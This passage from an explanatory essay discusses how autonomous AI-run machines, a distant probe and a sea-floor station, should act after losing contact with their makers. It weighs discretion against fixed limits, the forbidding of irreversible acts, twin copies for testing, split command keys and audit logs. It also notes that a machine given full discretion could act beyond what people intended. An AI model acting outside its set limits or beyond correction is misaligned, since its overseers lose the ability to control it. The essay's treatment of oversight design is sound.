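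The arrangements can also be combined. The probe could use its own judgement about what to observe, treat landing as forbidden and ask Earth to reconsider. This would lose some of the science if the signal was false, but avoid the one action that nobody could undo. An agency that distrusted even this arrangement could send a flyby probe with no lander.

### A station on the sea floor

Suppose an AI system runs a station four kilometres under the sea, where it records earthquakes and drills into the sediment. A ship used to visit every year, but none has signalled for twenty years. The station's microphones still pick up passing engines, so they evidently work and people are still at sea. The system has better evidence than the probe does that its makers have gone or lost interest.

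If the station waited for people, it would stop drilling and listen for a ship, which would lose little. If it needed a renewal every year, it would have shut down long ago and lost about 19 years of earthquake records. Under fixed limits, it could keep recording, leave the sediment alone and release a float each year with its data and position. Giving it full discretion would add little, since a ship could reach the station within days or weeks of finding a float. Never installing the station would make sense mainly at a fragile site, such as a hot spring with rare animals.

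Fixed limits work best here too, but a mistake in them would matter less because someone who found a float could visit the station and correct its instructions or take the station away.

### Preparing for the loss of contact

Before launch, the originator can take several steps that would help under any default, such as having outsiders review the mission. Agencies already do this for contamination within the solar system, where COSPAR's standards depend on the target and on whether a mission will fly past, orbit or land. *Ethical Exploration* recommends that the review of a crewed Mars mission also cover ethics, early enough to change the design, because nobody can predict how the crew would affect any Martian microbes. A review of what a learning machine would do after decades of silence is still only a proposal.

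Engineers could also keep a working copy of the machine on Earth. JPL has a full-size twin of the Perseverance rover and uses it to test new software and manoeuvres. A steward without the original engineers could test a command on the twin before sending it. A system that learns would be harder to copy, because its twin would also need everything the original had learned. If the original were at Proxima, the twin would be at least 4.25 years out of date, because data would take that long to reach Earth.

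A steward needs to be able to prove its authority to the machine. The group that took over ISEE-3 did not need a secret key, but many modern satellites accept only commands with a cryptographic proof of origin. This keeps strangers out, but it also locks out a legitimate steward if the originator has lost the key.

Splitting the key among several holders reduces this risk. The organisation that manages the internet's address system does this with a backup of its most important key, which any five of seven people can help restore.

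| Shares needed to rebuild the key | Chance that the key survives |
|---|---|
| Any 1 of 7 | 99.98% |
| Any 3 of 7 | 97% |
| Any 5 of 7 | 65% |

If a probe's command key is split into shares, requiring more of them to command the probe makes it harder for a few holders to seize it, but easier to lose control of it altogether. Split keys are in use on Earth, but using them to hand a probe from one steward to another is still only an idea. *OuterSpace and AI* (2026), an essay from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, warns that quantum computers could undermine existing encryption and threaten command networks. A forty-year probe would therefore need a secure way to replace its keys during the flight.

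The steward should be named and funded before launch. Haqq-Misra says interstellar missions will need unprecedented ways to pass on management and expertise between generations. A mission can lose capacity even while its originator survives. Ludwig and Taylor report in *Voyager Telecommunications* that staff cuts limited the Voyager team's ability to respond to anomalies.

Nuclear operators in many countries already set money aside to dismantle their plants, and a probe's originator could set money aside for its steward. If a small team and its antenna time cost $5 million a year, and investments earned 3% above inflation, a fund of about $130 million would last 51 years. About $167 million would pay for the team indefinitely. But no treaty requires such a fund. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for supervising a private probe but does not specify who must pay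 for that supervision over the decades.

Finally, the machine should keep a record that a later steward can audit. Spacecraft already do a simple version of this. Voyager 2's engineers programmed it to transmit a full copy of its memory every year. STEREO's error reports were only 20 bytes each, with an error code, the time and a few details. When STEREO-B failed, engineers recovered three packets of data, which were enough to suggest that the gyroscopes were at fault.

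An AI system's record would have to explain its choices as well as its faults, so it would be much larger. At 1,000 bits a second, a one-gigabyte log would take about three months to send. A probe at Proxima could send a summary first and let the steward request the rest. After sending a request, the steward would wait at least 8.5 years for the reply to begin arriving.
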